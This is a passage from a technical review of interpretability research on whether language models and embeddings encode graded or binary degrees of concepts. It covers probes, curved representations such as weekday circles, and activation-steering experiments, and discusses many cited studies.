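*CG-Probes* (Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the test of middle levels, although its purpose was to find a quick way to notice when a question to a hospital's chatbot needs a human. The researchers worked with oncologists to define three scales with grades from 0 to 2. Medical urgency runs from "I have a cough" through repeated diarrhoea after chemotherapy to a swollen face and trouble breathing. Psychological urgency runs from no distress through distress to suicidal intent. Topic sensitivity runs from administrative questions through ordinary medical ones to subjects such as prognosis and the end of life.

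Each axis was grade 2 minus grade 0, computed where possible from pairs of questions on the same topic. Grade 1 was used only to set thresholds on the axis, which leaves it as the one middle level to test.

The main score was weighted kappa, which measures agreement with the oncologists and penalises an error of two grades four times as much as an error of one. On the 90 real questions in the test, kappa was 0.65 for medical urgency, 0.81 for psychological urgency and 0.49 for topic sensitivity. These scores are somewhat optimistic, because Řeháček and colleagues chose the best embedding model and instructions using the same questions.

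Kappa alone can't show that grade 1 lies between grades 0 and 2. Labeling every grade 0 question correctly and calling all the others grade 2 would score 0.81, given the mix of medical urgency grades in the full pool of 400 questions. Řeháček and colleagues don't report the average projection of each grade, which would show directly where grade 1 lies.

For psychological urgency, two other details suggest that all three grades lie in order along the axis. First, the hospital's search logs contained only two real questions labelled as suicidal, so the 0.81 for real questions must come almost entirely from telling grade 1 from grade 0. Grade 1 therefore lies beyond grade 0, even though the axis was drawn without grade 1. Second, the AUROC for picking out grade 2 was 0.93. If grades 1 and 2 had the same distribution of projections, an AUROC that high would require at least 86% of the other questions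 to be grade 0, but the share in the full pool was 73%. Grade 2 therefore probably lies beyond grade 1.

That would make psychological urgency a graded code, but a language model wrote about 97% of the grade 2 questions in the pool, so they might lie further along the axis partly because of how they were written. The evidence for medical urgency also suggests a graded code, with an AUROC of 0.89. A smaller share of its emergencies are synthetic, about 65%, but its kappa is lower.

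For topic sensitivity, by contrast, the axis mostly separated administrative questions from medical ones (grades 0 and 1) and did poorly at distinguishing the most sensitive topics from ordinary medical ones. Řeháček and colleagues attribute this step-like pattern to how they drew the axis. They had no pairs on the same topic for this scale, and compared 82% of the sensitive questions with the average administrative one. The topic of a question accounted for 81% of the variance along the axis, compared with 12% and 22% for the two kinds of urgency. They conclude that a direction for sensitivity may exist but that their method did not find it. The benchmark and the cached embeddings are public, so anyone can calculate the missing averages.

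### What each result permits

The table applies to held-out projections and one set of labels. "Clearly" means by at least two standard errors, or somewhat more if the researcher picked the best of several steps. Sour and bitter fall in the "undecided" row because Radzikowski and Chen published no averages for the middle levels.

| Pattern of results | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| The axes' cosines are well below what sampling error would produce | The tests measure different directions, so a single step or slope is the wrong description |
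| No curve clearly beats the flat line | No encoding found along this axis, though one may exist elsewhere |
| The Yes and No groups differ, but the middle levels fit both a step and a slope | Undecided: the embedding separates the groups, and the shape is unknown |
| One step clearly improves on the line, and the line adds nothing to it | Consistent with a binary code, with an upper limit on any remaining slope |
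| The line clearly improves on every possible step, and no step adds to it | Graded on average, and linear only on this scale of labels |
| The line and a step each clearly improve on the other | A slope with a jump, neither purely graded nor purely binary |
| Means rise clearly at every level, but unevenly | Graded on average, with unequal steps |
| A middle level lies clearly outside the range between the two ends | Not a step or a slope along this axis, and possibly a curve or a confound |
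| The middle means are intermediate, but the ratings are unreliable | Undecided: a blurred step and a slope would look the same |

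## When the order lies on a curve or in several dimensions

A middle level that falls outside the range of the two ends is an obvious sign of a curve, but a gentler curve can be mistaken for a step or a slope. Suppose the centroids of five levels lie in order, equally spaced, on a semicircle of radius 2.

| Level | Centroid | Distance from the previous level | Position from "none" to "very high" |
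|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | | 0 |
| Low | (0.6, 1.4) | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Moderate | (2, 2) | 1.5 | 2 |
| High | (3.4, 1.4) | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Very high | (4, 0) | 1.5 | 4 |

The embedding separates all neighbouring levels equally, with a gap of 1.5 between each pair. Projecting onto the straight axis from "none" to "very high" shrinks the first and last gaps to 0.6, but the two middle gaps only to 1.4. A plot of the projected means would look like a blurred step around "moderate".

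The levels are still in the right order along the axis, so rho can't reveal the bend. But the bend can lower rho when most items are near one end. In the invented data with 70% of items at "none", levels on a straight line with gaps of 0.19 standard deviations have an expected rho of 0.19. On a semicircle with the same gaps, rho falls to 0.12, almost the same as the 0.11 for a binary code.

The yes-or-no axis can also hide part of the order. If Yes means any level above "none" and the levels are equally common, the five levels fall at 0, 1.1, 2.7, 3.7 and 3.6 along that axis. "High" and "very high" look almost identical there, although their embeddings are as far apart as those of any other neighbouring levels.

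### Three checks for a bend

A researcher can check for a bend by examining the principal components of the level centroids, the distances between neighbouring levels, and the gap between linear and nonlinear regression. The table shows the results of these checks for four noise-free arrangements with the same number of items at each level. In the third arrangement, each step to the next level is at right angles to all earlier steps.

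| Arrangement | Positions from end to end | End-to-end distance, in steps | Centroid variance on the first component | Level variance explained by linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Semicircle | 0, 0.6, 2, 3.4, 4 | 2.6 | 78% | 98% |
| Perpendicular steps | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 65% | 100% |
| Single step | 0, 0, 4, 4, 4 | 1 | 100% | 75% |

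A second principal component reveals the bend in a curved order. Needing only one component doesn't show that a code is graded, because a binary code also needs only one. Distances help distinguish a binary code from a graded code on a straight line. The two ends of the line are four steps apart, whereas a binary code has only one step.

Regression is the weakest of the three checks. A linear regression explains 98% of the variance on the semicircle, so a nonlinear one can explain at most another 2%. A large gap between the two, like the one for head yaw in image encoders, shows that some information lies off the axis, but the levels may still lie on a curve when there is no gap.

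When the steps are perpendicular, each of the four directions is a binary code for one boundary, such as "at least moderate". Together they produce a perfectly linear gradient along the end-to-end axis, so they meet the definition of a graded code even though each one is binary.

Sampling error can look like extra dimensions. In the invented data, if items vary equally in 20 directions, nearly three quarters of the variance among the five estimated centroids would be error, even for a perfectly straight slope. To help correct for this, one can split the items into random halves and compute the difference between any two levels' centroids in each half. The dot product of the two differences equals the true squared distance on average, because the errors in the two halves are unrelated.

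### Why ordered items bend

Embeddings trained on which words occur together have a reason to bend. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, assumed that the association between two words depends only on how far apart they are on some scale. The years 1850 and 1860, for example, would be as closely associated as 1950 and 1960. If the association fades exponentially with distance, a word at position x on the scale has the principal components

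(a₁ sin k₁x, a₂ cos k₂x, a₃ sin k₃x, …)

where x runs from −1 to 1, the k's set how fast each wave oscillates and the a's set its size. The first component runs from one end of the scale to the other. The second is highest in the middle and low at both ends, so together they draw an arch. Scales that wrap around, like the months, form a circle. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in large language models. The shape of the months largely survived even when they removed every sentence in which two months occurred together, because many other words also vary with the season.

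FlavorGraph also learned from co-occurrence, so its ordered concepts could lie on a curve in the same way. But cooks often pair sour ingredients with sweet or fatty ones, so ingredients with similar sourness may not be the ones that appear together most often.

The analysis can also make a straight line look curved. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) mapped 401 members of the US House of Representatives by how often they disagreed in 669 votes. Because large distances are less reliable, they replaced each distance d with 1 − e^−d, which levels off. They showed that this replacement turns evenly spaced points on a line into a horseshoe. A researcher checking for a bend should therefore use the centroids themselves, not a similarity score that levels off.

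The same study, by Diaconis and colleagues, uses legislators' votes as a real example of steps adding up to an order. In its model, members to the left of a bill's cut-off vote one way and everyone else votes the other way. If the cut-offs are spread evenly across the political spectrum, the share of votes on which two members disagree equals the distance between them. The map of the actual votes contained two horseshoes, one for each party, which suggests a binary split between the parties with an order inside each.

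Straight-line distances can be a poor guide to order on a curve. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, gave Llama 3.1 8B simple sums about ages and averaged its activations for each answer. They fitted one curve through these averages and another through the model's average output probabilities. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.999. This is unsurprising, because distances along any two curves nearly match if both pass through the ages in the same order at fairly even intervals. Straight-line distances between the averaged activations had a correlation of only 0.36 with distances along the output curve, so these activations are far from lying on a straight line.

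### Counting the characters in a line

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires counting the characters since the last break. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve, and it takes six principal components to account for 95% of their variance. A linear regression on the activations after an early layer still predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, so a high R² does not show that the counts lie along a straight line.

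Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a curve is useful. First, the vectors for 150 positions can all have similar lengths on a curve, whereas on a straight line they would either be too close together to tell apart or have to be very long at the far end. Second, the network can rotate a curve to line up the count with the width of the line of text, which is impossible with a single dimension.

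Ten features describe the same curve, each active over its own range of character counts. One covers roughly 35 to 55 and the next roughly 45 to 65. Each feature roughly indicates whether the count is in its range, but the relative strengths of neighbouring features give the count itself. A researcher who tested only one of the middle features would find little correlation between its strength and the count, and might wrongly conclude that the model has no graded code.

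### Brackets, tables and indentation

Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves in their three models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. They averaged the activations for each value of a quantity, then counted how many principal components it took to explain 90% of the variance in these averages.

| Quantity | Values | Components needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0–10 | 1 |
| Table column | 0–8 | 1 |
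| Indentation level | 0–5 | 2–3 |
| Table row | 0–14 | 1–4 |
| Number size (power of ten) | 0–8 | 4–5 |

These counts depend on the model and the layer. In the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, the share of variance explained by the first component for indentation jumps to nearly 100%, while in the Gemma models it stays around half. Bassi and Tomar suggest that the simplest shapes appear when a token alone largely determines the value, as a bracket character does for depth. Number size had no clear order along its main components, even though linear probes could partly predict it, so a model can encode a quantity in some form without an obvious gradient or step.

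The single component for bracket depth is weaker evidence for a gradient than it seems. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the average activations for depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction, while the average for depth 0 points in a different one. Much of the first component could therefore reflect the binary difference between having open brackets and having none.

Bassi and Tomar also used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In the same layer, one feature responded sharply to depth 0, another rose steadily with depth, and a third peaked at the greatest depth. Four features ranked among the top 20 for more than one task. All four mainly detected the value zero, and Bassi and Tomar call them "beginning of structure" features.

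This looks like a graded code combined with a binary one, with a jump between zero and all other values. If FlavorGraph has a similar jump for a taste, an axis drawn from "none" will mix the jump with the gradient. A second axis from "low" to "very high", drawn without the "none" items, would show whether any gradient remains.

Bassi and Tomar acknowledge that centroids can be well ordered even when the individual items are not. The items at one value may be widely scattered or form several clusters, and their average can still fall in the right place relative to the other averages.

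### Learning an order from neighbouring pairs

A model can also develop a graded code from purely binary training data. In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) gave 10, 15 or 20 items a hidden order and trained a one-layer transformer to predict which of two items came first, using only neighbouring pairs. As the model learned to order distant pairs it had never seen, its embeddings lined up by rank. With 15 items, the correlation between rank and the first principal component reached 0.96. The model was also more confident when the two items were further apart in the order.

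Singh explains the line with a small optimisation problem. If s_i is the score of item i along the axis the model reads, each item must exceed the previous one by at least a margin γ:

s_(i+1) − s_i ≥ γ

Weight decay, which penalises large weights, favours the shortest embeddings that satisfy this condition. Any component off the axis adds length without helping to satisfy it, so the embeddings lie on a straight line with equal gaps of γ.

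In the trained model, the gaps were wider at the two ends. Singh attributes this to the end items having only one neighbour, but the proof already accounts for this and still gives equal gaps. A better explanation is that real training has no fixed margin. Widening a gap in the middle pushes many items outwards, while widening the last gap moves mainly one item, so weight decay penalises it less.

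The order was also temporary. Both the line and the accuracy on distant pairs got worse with further training, and Singh reports results from when that accuracy was highest. Finding no gradient in one version of a model therefore doesn't mean earlier or later versions lack one.

Singh then tested a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on digits, months and size adjectives such as "tiny" and "enormous". The digits correlated with rank at about 0.81, but only on the second component, because "0" lay far from the other digits on the first. This is another case of zero standing apart from an otherwise graded code. The directions for the three sets were nearly perpendicular to each other, so the model doesn't seem to have a general direction for order.

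For months, the correlation was 0.41, which Singh reads as a sign that months form a circle. This is weak evidence if 0.41 is the highest correlation among the top three components, because that highest value would average about 0.40 for twelve items in random order. If the months formed a clean circle, their order would have a correlation of at least 0.56 with one of the circle's two components.

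### Weekdays

A circle has no ends, so a researcher using ordinal projection has to pick two points as the ends. Suppose the days of the week lie evenly around a circle and the researcher draws an axis from Monday to Sunday, which are neighbours. The days then project in the order Tuesday, Wednesday, Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Friday, Saturday. Rho is still 0.79, which is too high for a single step and could easily be mistaken for evidence of a gradient.

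In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circular representations of weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They first grouped similar features from sparse autoencoders, then looked at the principal components of the activations each group reconstructs. The circle usually appeared in the second and third components, while the first corresponded to intensity, so the full shape was closer to a cone. Checking only the first component would miss the order of the days or months.

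To find such a circle directly, Engels and colleagues fitted a regression with two targets for each day,

(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

where d numbers the days. They count a feature as truly multidimensional if no rotation splits it into independent parts or into parts that are never active together.

The days formed seven clusters with little between them. Engels and colleagues looked for intermediate positions by comparing phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" in a late layer of Mistral. The early phrase lay closer to Sunday and the late phrase closer to Tuesday, which suggests a continuous circle of time.

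*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) repeated this test in Llama 3.1 8B with controls. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3° around the circle, where neighbouring days are 44–60° apart. Descriptions unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it by similar amounts. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the circle.

Prompts that left the day uncertain didn't fill the gaps between days either. In prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", evenly balanced wording mostly moved the activation towards the centre of the circle rather than around it from one day to the other. The centroid of the activations for such a prompt could still lie between two days, even if each activation lay near one of them.

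Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary web text once they removed the effect of context. Before this correction, the activations for a single weekday were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days. They then put all seven days into each text and subtracted the average of the seven activations, which reduced the scatter to 0.23 and left seven distinct clusters. When they moved an early-layer activation around the circle in equal steps, the later layers changed little near each day and quickly between days.

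So weekdays seem to have an order without degrees, which is neither a gradient nor a binary code. This may not apply to sweetness, because many foods lie between "low" and "moderate", while nothing lies between Monday and Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues accept that weekdays may be especially likely to look discrete, and leave continuous concepts such as colour to later work.

### Comparing shapes

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compare possible shapes with a single score. For each shape, they define the ideal distance d between two labels. On a line it is the difference between the labels, and for separate clusters it is 0 within a cluster and 1 between clusters. They then fit a linear projection W that reproduces these distances, and measure its error on held-out items x:

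stress = Σ(‖Wx_i − Wx_j‖ − d_ij)² / Σd_ij²

The best shape depended on the question as well as the concept. In prompts giving three people's birthdays, the dates usually formed a circle when the question was whose came first, but they formed clusters when the question was who was born in a particular season. Because the same dates can look ordered or categorical in the same model, any conclusion about whether a concept is graded should specify the prompt used.

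Random labels gave a much worse fit, but several shapes often scored nearly the same. To separate them, Tiblias and colleagues ranked the shapes on 500 resamples of the data. As with repeated cross-validation, this can make even a tiny difference look significant, so reporting near-ties as ties would be safer.

Some concepts have many values but no order, such as animals. *Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces* (2026) proposes representing them with affine subspaces, a generalisation of directions to several dimensions. An affine subspace contains all the points

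b + Lq

where the columns of L are a few directions, q gives the position along each, and the offset b moves the whole space away from zero.

*MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tested such spaces by inserting random points from them into language models and scoring the resulting text out of 2. The score rewards fluent text that follows the instructions and covers a wide range of the concept. In Gemma-3-1B, the best affine subspace scored 1.59, and the difference of means, used as a single direction, scored 1.04. Random points around the concept's centre scored 1.39 without any special directions, so much of the subspace's advantage came from its offset to that centre.

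For weekdays, Appapogu and colleagues also tried a closed curve through the seven centroids. The curve scored higher than the best affine subspace in Gemma-3-27B (1.93 compared with 1.84) but lower in Llama 3.1 8B (1.71 compared with 1.81). These scores don't show whether a concept is graded, because they increase with variety and don't measure whether a particular point produces a particular day.

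### Two features on one axis

A linear probe can miss a concept even when it lies entirely on one straight line. A small classifier labels short texts with eight yes-or-no features, including whether they mention food or a country. At one of its layers, linear probes detect seven of the eight with an AUROC of at least 0.995. For country, the linear probe scores 0.487, no better than guessing, while a small nonlinear network scores 0.987.

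The classifier stores country on the same axis as food. The projection onto this axis is positive if the text mentions food and negative if it doesn't. It is close to zero if the text mentions a country and far from zero in either direction if it doesn't. The square of the projection alone detects country with an AUROC of 0.976. The two features are unrelated in the data, where all four combinations are about equally common.

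Centroid separation fails here because texts with and without a country have nearly the same centroid. Cohen's d would be about zero even though the concept is binary and the layer encodes it almost perfectly. For food, the projections should fall into four rough groups, in the order neither, country only, both, food only. These could be mistaken for four degrees of food, although the classifier stores only two yes-or-no answers.

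A vector's length can also encode degree. Lee and colleagues list a type of recurrent network that represents a token's position in a sequence by concentric shells, so the vector's length matters more than its direction. If an embedding stored sourness only as distance from zero, equally often in both directions, the centroids for all sourness levels would coincide, and both the graded and binary tests would fail. The sour and non-sour ingredients in FlavorGraph have different centroids, so this can't be the whole explanation for its results.

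A researcher can look for a code based on size by comparing the spread of the projections at each level as well as their means. They can also add squares and products of the embedding's numbers to a regression. An embedding of 300 numbers has 45,150 of these, far too many for 1,032 ingredients, so the regression should use only a few principal components. Eight components were enough for country in the text classifier, with an AUROC of 0.973. A weaker signal, such as the taste of an ingredient, might lie outside the components the researcher keeps.

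## Whether the model uses the degree it encodes

The tests so far all use something the researcher built, such as an axis or a regression, to read a concept from the embeddings. They don't show whether the model itself responds to the concept, let alone to its degree.

Researchers can't test whether FlavorGraph uses the degree it encodes, because once trained it is a fixed table of numbers and no later stage of the model uses them. A researcher could move rice along the sweet axis and look up the nearest ingredients, but the result would depend on the lookup rule the researcher chose. In a language model, each layer's activations feed into the next layer and eventually into the choice of a word, so a researcher can change the activations and observe the effect on the output.

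A model may not use the information a probe can read from its activations, and it may use information the probe mostly misses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that activations may contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found both kinds of mismatch in image models that count objects. At the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the activations for the objects, but replacing those activations no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them did change the answer, although probes recovered little about the count.

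A good probe score is also weak evidence of how the probe's direction affects the model's behavior. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) trained probes for several traits of an AI agent. The probes for eagerness to use tools and willingness to take risks had almost the same R² (0.792 and 0.795). Adding the tool-use direction to the activations made the agent use more tools, but adding the risk direction only made it less active. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar difference between features within single probes. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on changed the output much more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on.

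### Ordered activations and wrong answers

The gap matters for degree in particular, because a model can order items internally and still give poor ratings. In *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four models that take both images and text. They asked each model to give a digit for a person's age group, the severity of an eye disease, the period of an old colour photograph or the aesthetic quality of an image. They also trained linear probes to predict the same labels from the models' activations.

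| Task | Model | Levels | Rho between label and probe | Correct answers by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | Qwen3-VL | 8 | 0.94 | 58% |
| Aesthetic quality | Gemma-4 | 5 | 0.92 | 21% |
| Period of photograph | Qwen3-VL | 5 | 0.84 | 33% |

Across all the models and tasks, the probes were more accurate than the models' own answers by 16 to 77 percentage points. Part of this gap arises because the probes learned from labelled examples where each level begins and ends, while the models answered without any. Accuracy also doesn't measure how far off a wrong answer is. Qwen2.5-VL got 57% of the age groups right, and its average error was 0.54 groups, so its wrong answers missed by only about 1.3 groups. Its answers therefore kept most of the order. For the photographs, Qwen3-VL's average error was 0.95 levels. Always naming the middle period would give an error of 1.2 if the five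 periods were equally common, so Qwen3-VL's answers lost much of the order.

Li and colleagues trace the problem to the final step, where the model scores each digit by taking the dot product of the model's activation with that digit's vector. Only about 1% of the squared length of the probe's direction lies in the space spanned by the digits' vectors. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a common size for such models, a random direction would have only about 5/4,096 = 0.12% of its squared length in the space spanned by five digits' vectors. The probe's direction therefore overlaps with that space several times more than a random direction would.

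To make use of the order, Li and colleagues trained small additional components that read the activations and adjust the digit scores. For eye disease, this raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 16% to 92%. The result confirms that the activations contain the information, but the new components use it, rather than the original model. Describing the scale and the answer format in the prompt also raised the probes' rho for eye disease, from between 0.26 and 0.37 to about 0.76. At least some of the order at the point of answering therefore appears only when the model has been told what to rate.

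### Adding multiples of the axis

To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers add it to the activations while the model is running. This is called activation steering:

new activation = activation + α × a

Here a is the axis and α is the steering strength. A test for degree needs several strengths, an output measure with more than two values (such as a rating from 0 to 7), a measure of coherence, and a comparison with random directions of the same length. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* uses seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. It also counts the inputs whose output moves the wrong way, which an average can hide.

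| Output as α grows | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Changes by degrees | Later layers respond to intermediate positions on the axis | Whether ordinary inputs ever produce those positions |
| Flips at a threshold | The direction affects the output | Whether the threshold is in the encoding, in later layers or in the choice of a word |
| Breaks down | The push is too strong for the model to work normally | Whether the code is graded or binary |
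| Doesn't change | This push has no effect at this layer | Whether the model uses the concept along another direction or at another layer |

Testing whether the model uses the degree it encodes requires measuring the model's own output. Cho (2026), in *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, shifted representations of sentences containing words like "some" and "warm" by different amounts, but then compared the shifted representations with those of other sentences instead of passing them through the later layers. This tests the geometry of the representations but doesn't show whether the model uses it.

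A lack of change often means that the axis is a poor one for steering. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compared the effect of difference-of-means directions for 24 binary concepts with how well each concept lined up with the model's output words. The rank correlation was 0.86 to 0.90, and some concepts present in the activations didn't respond to steering. How the probe is fitted also matters. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that directions from ridge regression, which penalises large weights, were close to directions fitted directly for their effect on the output. The paper recommends choosing the size of the penalty by that effect instead of by how well the probe predicts.

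Breakdown occurs because most language models rescale their activations to a standard size before using them. If α is very large, the added vector is much larger than the original activation, so little remains after rescaling except the added vector's direction. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that the output then stops depending on the prompt. They also found that a small push in either direction makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text, by an amount proportional to α².

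### Why a threshold doesn't show a binary code

An output can flip suddenly even if the activations change in equal steps. Suppose a model chooses between a word that expresses a concept and one that doesn't, and each unit of α adds the same amount k to the log odds of the first word. If its log odds start at c, its probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(c + kα))

The table shows two cases in which the words are equally likely at α = 3.

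| Steering strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | 18% | 27% | 38% | 50% | 62% | 73% | 82% |
| k = 2 | 0.2% | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |

The activation moves by the same distance at every step in both rows, but the second row looks like an on/off switch. If the model always picks the more likely word, its choice flips at exactly 3 in both rows.

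Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived a similar S-shaped curve for a simplified language model and tested the prediction on eleven real ones. They steered these models towards concepts such as joy and evil, and another model judged whether the concept was present in the generated text. The share of texts with the concept mostly followed the predicted shape. But the probability of most words related to the concept rose, peaked and then fell as a few other words became the most likely, so tracking a single word could wrongly suggest that the concept was fading.

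A smooth curve doesn't prove a graded code either. In the simplified model, every training text either belongs to a concept or doesn't, yet steering still raises the concept's probability smoothly. A push halfway along the axis can create an activation that the model would never produce by itself, and the output shows only how later layers respond to it. The mean projection at each level shows where ordinary inputs lie. Evidence that a model uses degree has to include both the projections and the steering results. A good way to combine them is to push items from the lowest level by the measured distance to each higher level and check whether the output matches that level.

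Very strong steering can also produce jumps in behavior that have nothing to do with the encoding. In Yap's experiment, the agent made no tool calls in 38% of tasks without steering. At a strength of 2 along the tool-use direction, this rose to 58%. At 3, the agent made an average of 4.3 calls per task, compared with 1.3 without steering. But at that strength, the added vector was 12.8 times the typical size of the activations, so the jump is weak evidence about how the model encodes eagerness in normal use.

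### Emotion, style and storms

The most detailed measurements of degree in steered text come from human readers. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) steered a version of Llama 3 towards six emotions. They built each direction from Reddit comments labelled by the kind of emotion but not by its intensity. Then 190 people used scales from 0 to 7 to rate texts generated at eight steering strengths. The last column shows how comprehensible they found the texts steered towards disgust.

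| Strength | Disgust | Fear | Joy | Sadness | Comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 2.57 | 1.35 | 5.83 |
| 0.05 | 0.78 | 1.35 | 3.46 | 1.34 | 5.86 |
| 0.10 | 1.32 | 2.29 | 3.57 | 1.96 | 5.87 |
| 0.15 | 1.98 | 2.17 | 3.81 | 2.30 | 5.70 |
| 0.20 | 3.21 | 2.53 | 4.11 | 2.92 | 4.97 |
| 0.25 | 4.54 | 4.03 | 4.28 | 3.23 | 4.66 |
| 0.30 | 4.60 | 4.50 | 4.63 | 3.68 | 3.47 |
| 0.35 | 4.86 | 4.80 | 3.83 | 3.54 | 2.77 |

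Sadness rises fairly evenly between 0.05 and 0.30. Disgust looks more like a blurred step, with over 60% of its increase between 0.15 and 0.25. Joy peaks and then falls. Surprise, which is not in the table, barely changes (1.47 without steering and 1.18 at the highest strength).

The ratings behind these averages varied widely. At a strength of 0.20, the ratings for disgust had a standard deviation of 2.76. On a scale from 0 to 7, no distribution with a single peak can have a standard deviation above 7/3 = 2.33, so the ratings must have formed at least two groups. The average of 3.21 therefore doesn't mean that most readers saw moderate disgust. Either some texts expressed much more disgust than others, or readers disagreed about the same texts. The spread of ratings for each text would help distinguish these explanations.

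Other studies have also found gradual changes, but with automatic judges or over a narrow range:

- In *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026), a language model rated emotional intensity from 0 to 100. For one of the steered models, the average over several emotions rose from 72.5 to 84.2 as the strength increased.
- In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026), the similarity between generated speech and a target emotion rose smoothly from 0.77 to 0.86 as the strength went from −60 to 60.
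- In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), most personality traits peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined, while coherence fell almost to zero.

*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) tested a seven-level slider for writing styles such as formality. The slider multiplies the change that a phrase like "in a formal tone" makes to the log probability of each possible next word, without changing the activations. According to an automatic judge, each level on the slider raised the intensity of the style by an average of 0.61 levels, compared with 0.32 when the level was requested in the prompt, as in "formality: 2/7". The slider's effect levelled off when the phrase's normal effect was multiplied by about 3.3. Neither result tests an internal axis, but the levelling-off shows again that equal steps in log probability need not produce equal steps in the text.

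The closest match to ordinal projection is an art project, *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (Wei, Cayley and colleagues, 2026). An artist rated all 529 paragraphs of Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon* on the Beaufort wind scale, from 0 (calm) to 12 (hurricane). The researchers drew an axis between the calmest and stormiest paragraphs, leaving out those rated 3 to 9. They then steered a small Llama model to follow the rise and fall of the storm over hundreds of passages.

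With one preset push for each target level, the output's storminess, measured by a probe, correlated with the target at a rho of 0.80. That is only slightly above the 0.75 that a single step can reach without ties. The researchers then generated several passages with different pushes each time and kept the one whose probe score was closest to the target. Rho rose to 0.96, but this is circular because the same probe was used to choose and score the passages. When the artist rated passages in random order without seeing the targets, rho was still 0.88. The model can therefore produce intermediate degrees of storminess, though a fixed push doesn't produce them reliably. Preset pushes also raised the share of passages that a judge called degenerate, from 50% without steering to 65%.

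### Birth years and populations

Numbers make the output easier to measure because the model's answer is a quantity. In an early version of the test, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found directions in Llama 2 13B that predicted its answers about people and places (*Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*). For each property, they pushed the activations for 100 new people or places along these directions, staying within the range of normal activations.

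The rank correlation between the push and the answer was 0.88 for elevation, 0.84 for birth year, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. Elevation responded to steering better than population or longitude did, even though it was the hardest property to predict from the activations, with an R² of 0.43 compared with at least 0.79 for the others. Longitude is a special case because it wraps around at 180°.

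The answers often moved in jumps. The unsteered model gave the German town of Zittau a population of 40,000. The smallest upward push raised this to 10 million, and stronger ones raised it to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion. The last two numbers match past populations of China and the world, and probably occur often in the training text. Rho for this example was still 0.98.

The directions were not very specific. Pushing along the birth-year direction also changed answers about the year of death, with a rho of 0.68. A person's birth and death years are related, so some change is reasonable. But in the smaller Llama 2 7B, the average rho was 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for the others, which suggests that part of each direction represents larger numbers in general.

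A straight axis may be a poor fit for numbers. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found that models from several families encode numbers as combinations of waves, an extension of the circular codes for weekdays. When a model got a division wrong, a probe designed for such waves still found the right answer in at least one layer 94% of the time, although checking many layers raises the chance of a match.

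To test whether the models use these codes, Štefánik and colleagues blended the activation with a pattern that their probe recognised as the right answer. At the layer and blending strength that worked best, this corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. The wave code therefore affects the answers. But they pushed the activation towards only one known number at a time, so the experiment doesn't show whether the answer would pass through the numbers in between.

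### Words of intensity

A model can also lose distinctions of degree between reading an instruction and acting on it. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* used ten intensity words in requests to Claude Haiku 4.5 to increase the share of time that architects spend on innovation, and the words produced only five different medians. "Moderately" had a median of 45%, lower than the 50% for the four weakest words. Adding randomness to the model's choice of words didn't restore the missing distinctions.

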